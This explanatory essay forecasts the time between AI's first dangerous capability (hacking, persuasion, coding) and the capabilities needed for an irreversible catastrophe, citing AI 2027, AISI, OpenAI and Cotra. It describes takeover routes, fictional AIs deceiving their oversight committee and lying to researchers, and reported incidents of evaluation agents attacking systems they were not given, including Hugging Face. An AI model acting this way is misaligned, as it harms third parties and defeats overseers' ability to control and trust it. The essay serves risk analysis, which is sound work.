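# Forecasts of the interval between the first dangerous AI capability and the full catastrophic combination

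## What the interval is and why its length matters

A dangerous capability is a skill that could let an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a person using one, do harm on a large scale. Expert hacking is a standard example. AI systems gain such skills at different times, and a catastrophe that humans could not reverse would probably take several of them together. A system that is brilliant at breaking into computers but cannot plan, persuade or do research could cause great damage, but people could still stop it. Some forecasters expect about a year between the first dangerous capability and the full set, while others expect decades. The length of this interval affects how much developers and governments could learn from smaller failures before they face a system whose failure would be irreversible.

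### Skills that arrive one at a time

An AI system can write excellent software and still be bad at learning an unfamiliar video game, though a person who can do the first can usually do the second. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story of how superhuman AI might arrive, includes a fictional model with this unevenness. The model, Agent-1, knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified programming problems very quickly, but it does badly at simple tasks that take a long time, such as beating a game it has never played. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) sees the same unevenness in real systems. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI passes from human to superhuman level, because different skills will cross that line at different times.

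Five capabilities recur in the forecasts. Coding is writing and repairing software. Cyber offence is finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's computer systems. Persuasion is changing what people believe or do. Research automation is using AI systems to do the research that produces better AI systems, which could make the other four capabilities arrive sooner. Robotics covers machines that act in the physical world, and a catastrophe may or may not require such machines.

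Some of these skills arrive almost together. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. Full research automation takes longer in the story because there is less data for learning "research taste", the sense of which experiments are worth running, and feedback is slower. Robots are also delayed, because factories are needed to build them.

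A single skill also has levels. Barak distinguishes between an AI that matches a top hacker of 2025, one that matches a top hacking team, and one that matches the strongest state agencies, and he expects noticeable gaps between these levels. Two forecasters can therefore disagree about whether the same system has the first dangerous capability because one sets the threshold at a top individual hacker and the other at a state agency.

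### The interval, the full combination and takeoff

The interval is the calendar time from the first dangerous capability to the full combination, which is the set of capabilities that together would be enough for AI to cause a catastrophe that humans could not reverse.

Researchers have no agreed list of the capabilities in the full combination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the AI research institute MIRI, gives several examples in his essay "AGI Ruin" of systems he thinks would already be lethal. One is a system smart enough to get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it can hack. That system needs cyber offence and research automation, but not robotics. Another forecaster may think that an AI would need people until machines can run power stations and factories. That forecaster would include robotics in the combination, so the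 interval would end later.

The full set of capabilities may be spread across several systems. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, sorts the possibilities in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* by who would have to act. In one case, a single AI agent could take over without help from other agents. In another, several agents could take over if they coordinated, and they are able to coordinate. He adds cases in which many agents seize power separately, over a short or long period, and humans lose control even though the agents have no shared plan. A forecaster who counts the combined capabilities of a population of agents will never put the end of the interval later than one who requires a single system, and may put it much earlier. This is because a population can take over if any one of its agents can do so alone.

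In Carlsmith's treatment, the full combination also depends on the state of the world, not just on the AI. He argues for keeping the rest of the world strong enough, through better defensive technology and widely spread power, that no single agent could ever succeed. Better defences would increase the capabilities an AI needs to cause a catastrophe, so a forecast that assumes today's defences may put the end of the interval too early.

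Takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, is related to the interval but distinct from it. Forecasters give its length in months or years, and most published figures concern takeoff because its start and end are easier to identify. The interval can begin well before takeoff, since a model can be a dangerous hacker while still worse than people at most other work. In *AI 2027*, the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence (an AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task) takes about nine months, but the story runs for about two years if counted from Agent-1's hacking skill. The interval can also end before or after takeoff does. An AI might have the full combination before it is superhuman at everything, or it might be superhuman at all mental work and still lack the robots that some forecasters require.

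Many of these forecasts use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *AI 2027* relies on a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which the time horizon for coding tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months from 2024 onward.

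Small differences in that rate can change the interval a lot. Suppose one dangerous skill appears when models can handle a task that takes a working day, or eight hours, and the next appears when they can handle one that takes a working month, or roughly 170 hours. Getting from the first to the second takes a little over four doublings. The gap is about two and a half years at seven months per doubling, and about a year and a half at four months. This calculation assumes that the trend holds and that task length separates the two skills. The second assumption is weak for persuasion and robotics, because METR's tasks measure software work.

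### A timeline and an interval are different forecasts

A timeline gives the date when something arrives, and an interval is the time between two arrivals. Public debate about AI mostly concerns timelines, so disagreements about intervals can go unnoticed.

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ada and Ben, both expect the full combination in 2036, when AI could become able to end human control. Ada thinks the first dangerous capability arrived in 2026, while Ben, who sets a higher bar for danger, expects it in 2034. Ada's interval is therefore ten years and Ben's is two. In Ada's world, people spend a decade with systems that can do serious but recoverable harm, and they can watch what goes wrong. In Ben's world, the systems look fairly harmless until shortly before the full combination arrives. If surprising results led Ben to move both his dates five years earlier, his timeline would be much shorter,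 but his interval would still be two years.

How much an interval's length matters depends on what people can do in that time. The useful unit is the correction cycle, the time needed to notice a failure, diagnose it, change the system or the rules, and check that the change worked. If one cycle took a year, Ada's interval would hold about ten cycles and Ben's only two.

Years inside the interval may also be worth more than years before it. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes this argument about takeoff. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) During a slow takeoff, researchers could run experiments on very powerful systems, and most of the useful safety work might happen then. The essay adds that if a slow takeoff requires an earlier start, the gain has to outweigh the loss of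 the years beforehand. Ada's extra years involve no such loss compared with Ben's, because both forecasters give the same last date. An interval can be lengthened by an earlier beginning or a later end, but only a later end postpones the catastrophe.

### The first critical try

The interval's length matters because of a claim about alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Yudkowsky argues that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at operating a system of dangerous intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone, leaving no one to try again. He grants that developers will learn all sorts of things beforehand from weaker systems that cannot kill them. He thinks people would eventually find the ideas that work if they had unlimited retries, and that most of the danger comes from not having those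 retries.

Barak pictures a critical period spread over many models. He expects several generations of AI to take on steadily larger roles, and accidents to grow in size well before any system could kill everyone, so that people have "more than one chance to get it right". He allows that people might explain the accidents away and fail despite these chances.

A longer interval helps whether Yudkowsky or Barak is right, but for different reasons. If Yudkowsky is right, there is still only one final test, and the extra years allow more rehearsals, whose lessons may or may not transfer to it. A longer interval helps more directly if Barak is right, because people do most of the correcting between the first dangerous skill and the last. Some researchers hold views between these two. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that there will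 be a critical try, but he thinks earlier experiments can teach something.

### Three kinds of forecast

Forecasts of the interval come as scenarios, questions on forecasting platforms, and expert estimates. Few of them cover the interval exactly as defined above, so comparing them requires keeping track of what each author or group was forecasting.

A scenario describes one possible future in order. Of the three forms, only a scenario shows which skill comes first, what it makes possible and why the next one follows. It does not, by itself, give the probability of its path, and a vivid story can look more certain than its writers are. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe theirs as one of many possible futures. The pace of its decisive year, 2027, was roughly their median guess, and they thought that progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. Taken at face value,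 that means the year's progress could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

On forecasting platforms, hundreds of people each submit a probability distribution, the platform combines them, and the result shifts as they change their minds. The question closest to the interval was written by a user of the platform Metaculus. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks for the number of months between weak AGI, defined as a system that passes a fixed list of tests, and the first superintelligent AI. The combined forecast was 32.6 months in autumn 2025 and 28.1 months in a 2026 reading, with the middle half of the distribution running from under nine months to almost ten years. A platform can show how unsure its forecasters are, which no single story can do, but it cannot show the reasons for their forecasts. The question also leaves out whatever happens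 between a first dangerous skill and weak AGI, and 357 people had answered it, compared with about 1,800 for the question on when weak AGI will arrive.

Expert estimates range from a single researcher's judgement to surveys of thousands. Christiano thinks the passage from AI with a "large impact on the world" to an unrecognisably transformed world will more likely take years than decades, with a real chance of months. An individual can give reasons and choose the end points that matter to the argument, but the estimate is one person's opinion. A survey can show what a whole field believes, but surveys usually ask when a milestone will arrive rather than how long the interval between two milestones will be. The milestones also often require far more capable AI than a catastrophe would. In the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor cites a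 survey in which the median expert gave AI an even chance of automating every human job by 2116.

| Length | Forecast | Stretch of time it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About a year | Scenario: *AI 2027* | Superhuman coder to superintelligence |
| Two to three years | Platform question: Metaculus | Weak AGI to superintelligence |
| Decades | Expert survey cited in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* | The present to the automation of all human jobs |

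Part of the spread in this table comes from the third column. A catastrophe might need far less than the automation of every job, so the survey's date sets no lower limit on the interval. An expert could give that date and, without contradiction, expect the full combination much sooner.

The rest of the spread comes from a disagreement about how AI progress works. Scott Alexander (2025) describes it in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* from the side of the scenario, which he helped to write. Sceptics of a fast takeoff expect a shortage of computing power to slow the improvement of AI, and factory construction and regulation to slow its spread through the economy, so that each round of improvement waits for the one before and the whole process takes decades. Alexander and his co-authors reject the limit on improvement, arguing that smarter and faster AI researchers would get more out of the same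 computers. On that assumption, AI reaches superintelligence in a year or so, inside data centres, while the world outside has hardly changed.

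## Where the interval starts: coding, cyber offence and persuasion

An interval needs a first day, and people who agree about what AI systems can do may still disagree about when that day was. "The first dangerous capability has arrived" could mean at least four things, each of which gives a test to apply to the record:

- A developer declares that one of its models has crossed a danger threshold that the company wrote down beforehand.
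- An independent institute measures a model doing something harmful at the level of human experts.
- An AI system causes real harm that nobody told it to cause.
- AI reaches a milestone that forecasters defined in advance, such as a system that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers.

By December 2026, AI hacking had met the tests of declaration, measurement and harm, though with some reservations about each. AI persuasion had met the test of measurement, and the coding milestone was still a forecast.

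### Thresholds that a developer sets for itself

OpenAI grades its models under a Preparedness Framework, which requires stronger safeguards at higher levels of danger. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

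On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to reach that level. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of exploiting known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then directed Astra at a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

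OpenAI is judging its own product here, which is a reason for caution. But the finding delayed parts of Astra's development and release, so OpenAI had little obvious reason to exaggerate. A more specific doubt is that the threshold refers to "many" protected systems, while the expert assessments OpenAI describes cover one browser and one operating system. The two grades came about seven months apart, so even a forecaster who fully accepts OpenAI's judgement has two possible start dates for a single skill at a single company.

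### What the UK's AI Security Institute measured

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Among other things, it measures models' time horizons on hacking tasks at an 80% success rate. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The revision raises the growth in task length from a little under threefold a year to nearly sixfold. Two models released afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

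AISI could not say whether those two models marked a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also caps the amount of text a model may process on each task, which keeps old and new models comparable but understates what the new ones can do.

Short tasks test skills one at a time, so AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A range called The Last Ones requires 32 steps and simulates a small, weakly defended network where the attacker already has a foothold. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI said at the time that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks" (quoted in Computing, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack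 capability, warns AI Safety Institute*). A later version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10.

AISI then spent five months on Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two models had done so. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

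AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. The simulated network was small, and no security team was watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. AISI calls its results a floor. Both can be right, since the models may be capable of more than AISI saw and a competent security team might still stop them.

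Hacking therefore met the test of measurement in April 2026 if a weakly defended network is enough, or in December 2026 if the network must be well protected. It has not yet met the test if human defenders must be present. These results apply mainly to the lower levels of Barak's scale of hackers.

### Persuasion against champions and canvassers

AISI staff also worked on the most careful comparison so far between AI systems and skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first version June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for the statement, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted about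 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, among them four world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm moved it 5.9 points less than the AI did. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

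The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead disappeared, though by then the debaters had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect well. Whether those claims were true mattered much less, and participants were largely unable to tell which were accurate. This is worrying in a system that might mislead people, because false claims would weaken its persuasion only a little.

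Independent measurements have shown that AI can persuade strangers in text conversations, but it is much less clear whether it could do large-scale harm this way. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither group's effect on donations had lasted. The participants were also paid volunteers, and few voters would give a stranger 14 minutes of attention. Repeated conversations might make the effect last, but the experiments did not test that.

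The study also shows a problem with dating any capability by its measurement, which gives only the latest date by which the capability had arrived. The conversations began in October 2025, months before anyone outside the project could read the results.

### Harm that nobody ordered

AI agents have already harmed outsiders during tests of their hacking ability. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, and it describes the case as one of several across the industry (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

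The agents attacked targets they had not been given, which a safety case for a hacking system would have to rule out. However, the testers had asked them to hack something, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is less alarming than one that forms a harmful plan unprompted. The damage was nowhere near a catastrophe, so the incidents may mark the beginning of the interval but provide little evidence about its end.

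This test measures inclination as well as skill, so it is an unreliable way to tell when a dangerous capability has arrived. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a simulation to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its job. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of trials. Astra, which is better at hacking, never did. If the models behave the same way outside the simulation, a more dangerous model could attempt fewer attacks than a weaker one.

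Attacks in which people use AI count towards a dangerous capability, since the definition includes harm by someone using the system. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. The British government had not said who was behind the attack on its benefits department, according to *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber. If people directed these attacks, the attacks are not evidence that AI systems cause harm unasked.

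### How far coding falls short of full automation

Forecasters treat coding as a starting point, though it is harmless by itself, because AI systems that could do all the programming at an AI company might speed up the development of their successors. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is an AI that can do the AI-research programming of the best human coder, but faster, and cheaply enough for a company to run many copies. The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, now uses a milestone called the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Two of the group's forecasters gave median dates of 2028 and 2030 for this milestone.

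How far AI still has to go depends on the kind of programming. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" stands for software engineering), published in early 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems working on two projects that would take a person between 3 and 30 years. With an hour or two of human guidance at the start and some nudging later, the systems did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on each, though the code was of low quality. Projects like these suit AI because the system can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them.

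The systems did much worse on a task that required judgement. When asked to improve on a piece of AI research that others had already optimised well, they made as much progress as a strong professional would in anywhere from a few days to a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and at choosing which to pursue. The post estimates that this kind of judgement is improving substantially more slowly than the general ability to carry out long tasks. Most research at AI companies needs either such judgement or expensive experiments, so a company could not dismiss its engineers just because AI systems were good at easily checked programming.

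The models available in December 2026 are stronger than the ones Redwood Research used, so some of these gaps may have narrowed. Both Astra models did original security research while solving Zero Energy, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. But success at breaking into a network is easy to recognise, and AI systems were already strong at tasks of that kind.

### Why hacking might alarm governments before bioweapons

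If hacking is the first dangerous skill to arrive, that could affect how governments use the interval. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Alexander predicted that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. He reasoned that AI was improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking needs no laboratory supplies or dangerous chemicals, and that the world has more hackers than would-be terrorists. He expected intense pressure on governments to step in once AI mastered hacking. They would then have to face hard questions about AI security early, and some rules might exist by the time AI could help produce bioweapons.

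Events in 2026 strongly support the premise about coding, since AISI's doubling times shortened and the newest models exceeded the trend. The premise about materials has also held up, because AISI could watch a model carry out a complete attack inside a computer for a few hundred dollars, whereas a biological attack requires physical work. But AI already helps with part of that work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that people without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with only the internet. Hacking alarmed the public first, but it may not have been the first capability measured to be dangerous.

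The premise about numbers is the hardest to check. AI-assisted attacks on three governments are consistent with it, but they are weak evidence of how many people would attempt a biological attack if AI made one easier.

Alexander's prediction about alarm has largely come true, at least in Britain. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said at the end of November 2026 that the world had reached a "tipping point" with AI, and the NCSC told organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date. It is less clear that alarm will lead to rules. The NCSC responded to Zero Energy with advice on patching, monitoring and disconnecting old systems, and Haigh acknowledged that none of it was new.

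Alexander also assumed that leading companies would stay a year or two ahead of the best open models. For hacking, the lead looks shorter. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025 and expects open models might match the Astra results during 2027, as Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports. Anyone can download and run an open model, so a company cannot restrict who uses it. Governments that rely on an early hacking scare to prepare them for bioweapons may therefore have less time to write rules than Alexander supposed.

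### Different starting points give different intervals

The choice of starting point can matter more than the evidence for any one starting point. Suppose, for illustration, that the full combination arrives in January 2031.

| Event that starts the clock | Date | Resulting interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI first treats a model as High in cybersecurity | February 2026 | 4 years 11 months |
| A model completes AISI's 32-step range | April 2026 | 4 years 9 months |
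| OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | September 2026 | 4 years 4 months |
| AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy | December 2026 | 4 years 1 month |
| Automated coder, on the earlier AI Futures Project median | mid-2028 | 2 years 6 months |
| Automated coder, on the later AI Futures Project median | mid-2030 | 6 months |

The events of 2026 all fall within ten months of one another, so choosing a different one as the first dangerous capability changes the interval by less than a year. Starting from an automated coder instead shortens it by years, and with the later median it is about a tenth of the longest figure in the table. As with Ada and Ben, the end date is the same in every case.

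Published forecasts can therefore look further apart than they are. *AI 2027* allows nine months for takeoff, starting from a superhuman coder. If that coder arrived in mid-2028 and takeoff kept to that pace, superintelligence would come in spring 2029, a little over three years after OpenAI's first High model. A forecast of three years from the first dangerous AI hacker and a forecast of nine months from the first superhuman coder could therefore describe the same future.

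The better starting point depends on the purpose. To estimate how long people will have to learn from real incidents, it makes sense to count from 2026, when such incidents began. Counting from the arrival of the superhuman coder is better for judging how little time a company might have to react once AI does most of its programming, because including the earlier and probably slower years would hide the speed of the later ones.

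## Where the interval ends: superintelligence, self-sufficiency and robots

A forecaster who has picked a first day for the interval still has to pick a last one. No AI system has the full combination yet, so there is no event to date, and forecasters use a milestone instead. Four candidates matter most:

- Superintelligence, or AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task.
- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), a milestone in the AI Futures Project's forecasts: a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
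- AI that could take control from humans by working through people and computers alone, using hacking, persuasion, money and politics while humans still do the physical work.
- Self-sufficient AI, a set of AI systems that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The set includes the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain it.

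Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed the concept of self-sufficient AI in January 2026 because she found "AGI" too vague to forecast.

### How much skill a catastrophe takes

*AI 2027*'s takeoff figure and the Metaculus question on weak AGI both end the interval at superintelligence, but a catastrophe may require much less capability. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber humans and control more resources. They would then have the advantage if they coordinated against people. On this view, the interval could end at TED-AI or earlier.

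Karnofsky's argument depends on the number of AI copies as well as their skill, but the definitions of TED-AI and superintelligence don't specify a number. A few expert-level copies on closely guarded computers would have little advantage over anyone. In *AI 2027*, the fictional leading company, OpenBrain, runs 400,000 copies of its Agent-5 model with a shared memory. That many copies could be dangerous even if each were no better than a good human expert.

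The ability to take control through people and computers is closest to the meaning of the full combination, because the catastrophe is one that humans could not reverse. It is also the hardest of the four to forecast. Cotra considered a similar target but set it aside, partly because people disagree about what counts as a takeover. When AI would have this ability also depends on the world's defences, as Carlsmith argues, and on how much officials trust AI.

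### What self-sufficiency involves

Cotra's milestone is easier to picture because she lists the jobs the AIs would have to do. To keep running, they would have to operate large numbers of robots that repair and eventually replace power stations, data centres and chips. To multiply, they could first make their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. When they could make no further gains, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power supplies. In the longer run, as materials and energy sources ran short, they would need new ones, which would take science that humans do not yet have.

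This milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. An AI might be able to run every part of its own supply chain while people still built and maintained the power stations. If everyone then died, the AI might not be able to build robots fast enough to keep the electricity on. Cotra doubts that a gap between ability and deployment would last more than a couple of years, because AI companies face little regulation, adopt new technology quickly and already automate as much of their own research as they can. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows whether the few remaining human workers are replaceable.

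Weaker versions of the milestone differ in how many humans the AIs still need. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, agree that the number today is probably in the tens of millions, though nobody has mapped the supply chain and counted. Lee thinks that at least a decade before robots could replace humans, an AI could run a society through willing people wearing cameras and earpieces, but that this would still take tens of millions of them. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots could do most of the work, with only thousands of humans doing the rest.

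### The case for requiring robots, and the reply

An AI that killed everyone in 2026 would lose its electricity, spare parts and chip factories, and would soon stop running. Cotra therefore treats self-sufficiency as a condition for human extinction caused by AIs that intend to survive it. This is the main argument that the interval cannot end until robotics arrives.

Robots might not be enough either. In his debate with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on much of this knowledge, since automating the work is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest from textbooks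 and trial and error.

The supply-chain argument gives a self-preserving AI a reason to wait, but it does not rule out AI causing an extinction earlier. A person who used AI to start a pandemic might not care whether the data centres kept running. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an outside tester retrains the model Agent-3-mini on public data about biological weapons in July 2027. The government concludes that terrorists who obtained the model would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. No superintelligence or robot workforce exists at that point in the story. Real attackers would need people to do laboratory work, but if such an attack became possible, the interval would end without robots.

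The usual reply to the supply-chain argument concerns a different catastrophe, in which humans survive but permanently lose control. An AI that depended on human workers could persuade, pay or coerce them. In *AI 2027*, very high pay draws people who have lost their jobs to special economic zones, where governments waive ordinary regulation. Agent-5 tells them through phones and augmented-reality glasses how to build each part of a factory. Cotra also finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

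Lee doubts that people would accept a life of following an AI's orders through an earpiece. His doubt applies mainly to people who know they are serving an AI. The workers in *AI 2027* believe they have well-paid jobs in a national project, and many people already follow detailed instructions at work without asking who wrote them. This argument is weaker when the AI needs specialists, because a few thousand engineers who understood what was happening could refuse to cooperate and might be impossible to replace.

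Progress in robotics therefore raises the danger gradually, because each improvement lowers the number of people an AI needs. An AI that needs tens of millions of people has to keep a whole economy working, which means winning over or controlling governments. If it needed only a few hundred, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors would be enough, and Cotra warns in her debate with Lee that takeover becomes a much more pressing worry at that scale. The interval could end well before an AI needs no people at all.

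### A superintelligence in an unchanged world

Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a situation in which superintelligences exist in a data centre but the world outside has hardly changed. There are no robot factories yet, and people still run the power stations and chip plants. Forecasters disagree most about whether the interval has ended by then, and the answer depends on which end point they use.

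A forecaster who thinks the full combination requires robots would say the interval has not ended, because an AI without them cannot replace a failed transformer or make a new chip, and people could cut off its electricity. A forecaster who requires only control through people and computers would ask whether anyone would actually do so.

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain presses on despite warnings about its models. In December 2027 its model Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it takes a slower route. It supplies the committee that oversees OpenBrain with evidence that it is trustworthy, gives excellent advice to members of Congress and military leaders, and trades small political favours. According to *AI 2027*, the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario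 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control, although the robot factories come later.

The other ending starts from the same committee and the same earlier model, Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research but cannot defend its own data centre. The committee votes to slow down, and OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to communicate. Researchers question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Agent-4 is not a superintelligence, which would be harder to control, but this ending shows that a very capable system's physical dependence on people can give them power over it once they have evidence against it.

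Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right about the hard case. Humans can still switch off an AI that has no robots, but this protects them only while they have a reason to do it and can agree to. An AI with no access to officials, money or the internet could not easily remove that reason, so a superintelligence kept this way might not end the interval. If officials consulted it for hours every day, as they do with Agent-5, the interval could end long before the first useful robot. The important date is when people become unable or unwilling to switch the AI off, which may be years before it stops needing them.

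### How fast factories could turn out robots

A forecaster who counts robots as part of the full combination needs to forecast how fast they can be manufactured. The best measurements come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up*, estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They do not trust that rate, because production started from almost nothing and most humanoids cannot yet do much useful work. Buyers mostly want them for research or marketing. Production of four-legged robots, which companies already use for inspection and security, was about 81,000 and doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, the most established kind of robot, took about eight years to double.

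Benjamin Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up* estimates how fast production could grow if robots became good enough to do many physical jobs. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms each, and a humanoid robot weighs about 80. If half the weight of car production could go into robots, existing factories could make close to a billion a year. Todd thinks this might take less than five years, because car companies switched to making tanks and planes within a few years in the Second World War. If car factories could not make the switch, he thinks growth would probably take much longer. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

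A reader of Todd's essay objects that weight is the wrong measure because cars tolerate loose fits but robots need many precise joints, which engineers still assemble and calibrate by hand. The reader adds that the supply of parts usually limits a factory more than the building does, and expects the move from laboratory to mass production to take 20 years.

Denain and Rivière find that the objection identifies the right bottleneck but is probably too pessimistic about how long it will last. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. If every suitable reducer went into humanoids, current supply would allow about 500,000 robots a year, roughly 30 times the 2025 output. Making reducers does not require clean rooms, as making chips does, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. If demand surged at the end of 2027, they think factories could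 clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusual luck.

On these figures, Todd's billion looks out of reach within five years at an ordinary pace. Even if output reached 10 million a year by the end of 2030, it would have to grow a hundredfold in the remaining two years. But Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots that help build other robots. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the process two to ten times faster than anything in the historical record.

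### The wartime comparison

*AI 2027* relies heavily on that kind of acceleration. In its scenario, economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028, a year after superintelligence. It takes the conversion of American industry in the Second World War as its model and assumes that a million superintelligences could direct a similar conversion about five times faster. The AIs would tell each worker by phone which part to install and would track every delivery from every supplier. *AI 2027* also cites a modern precedent, though without putting much weight on it: a claim by the head of Nvidia that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time.

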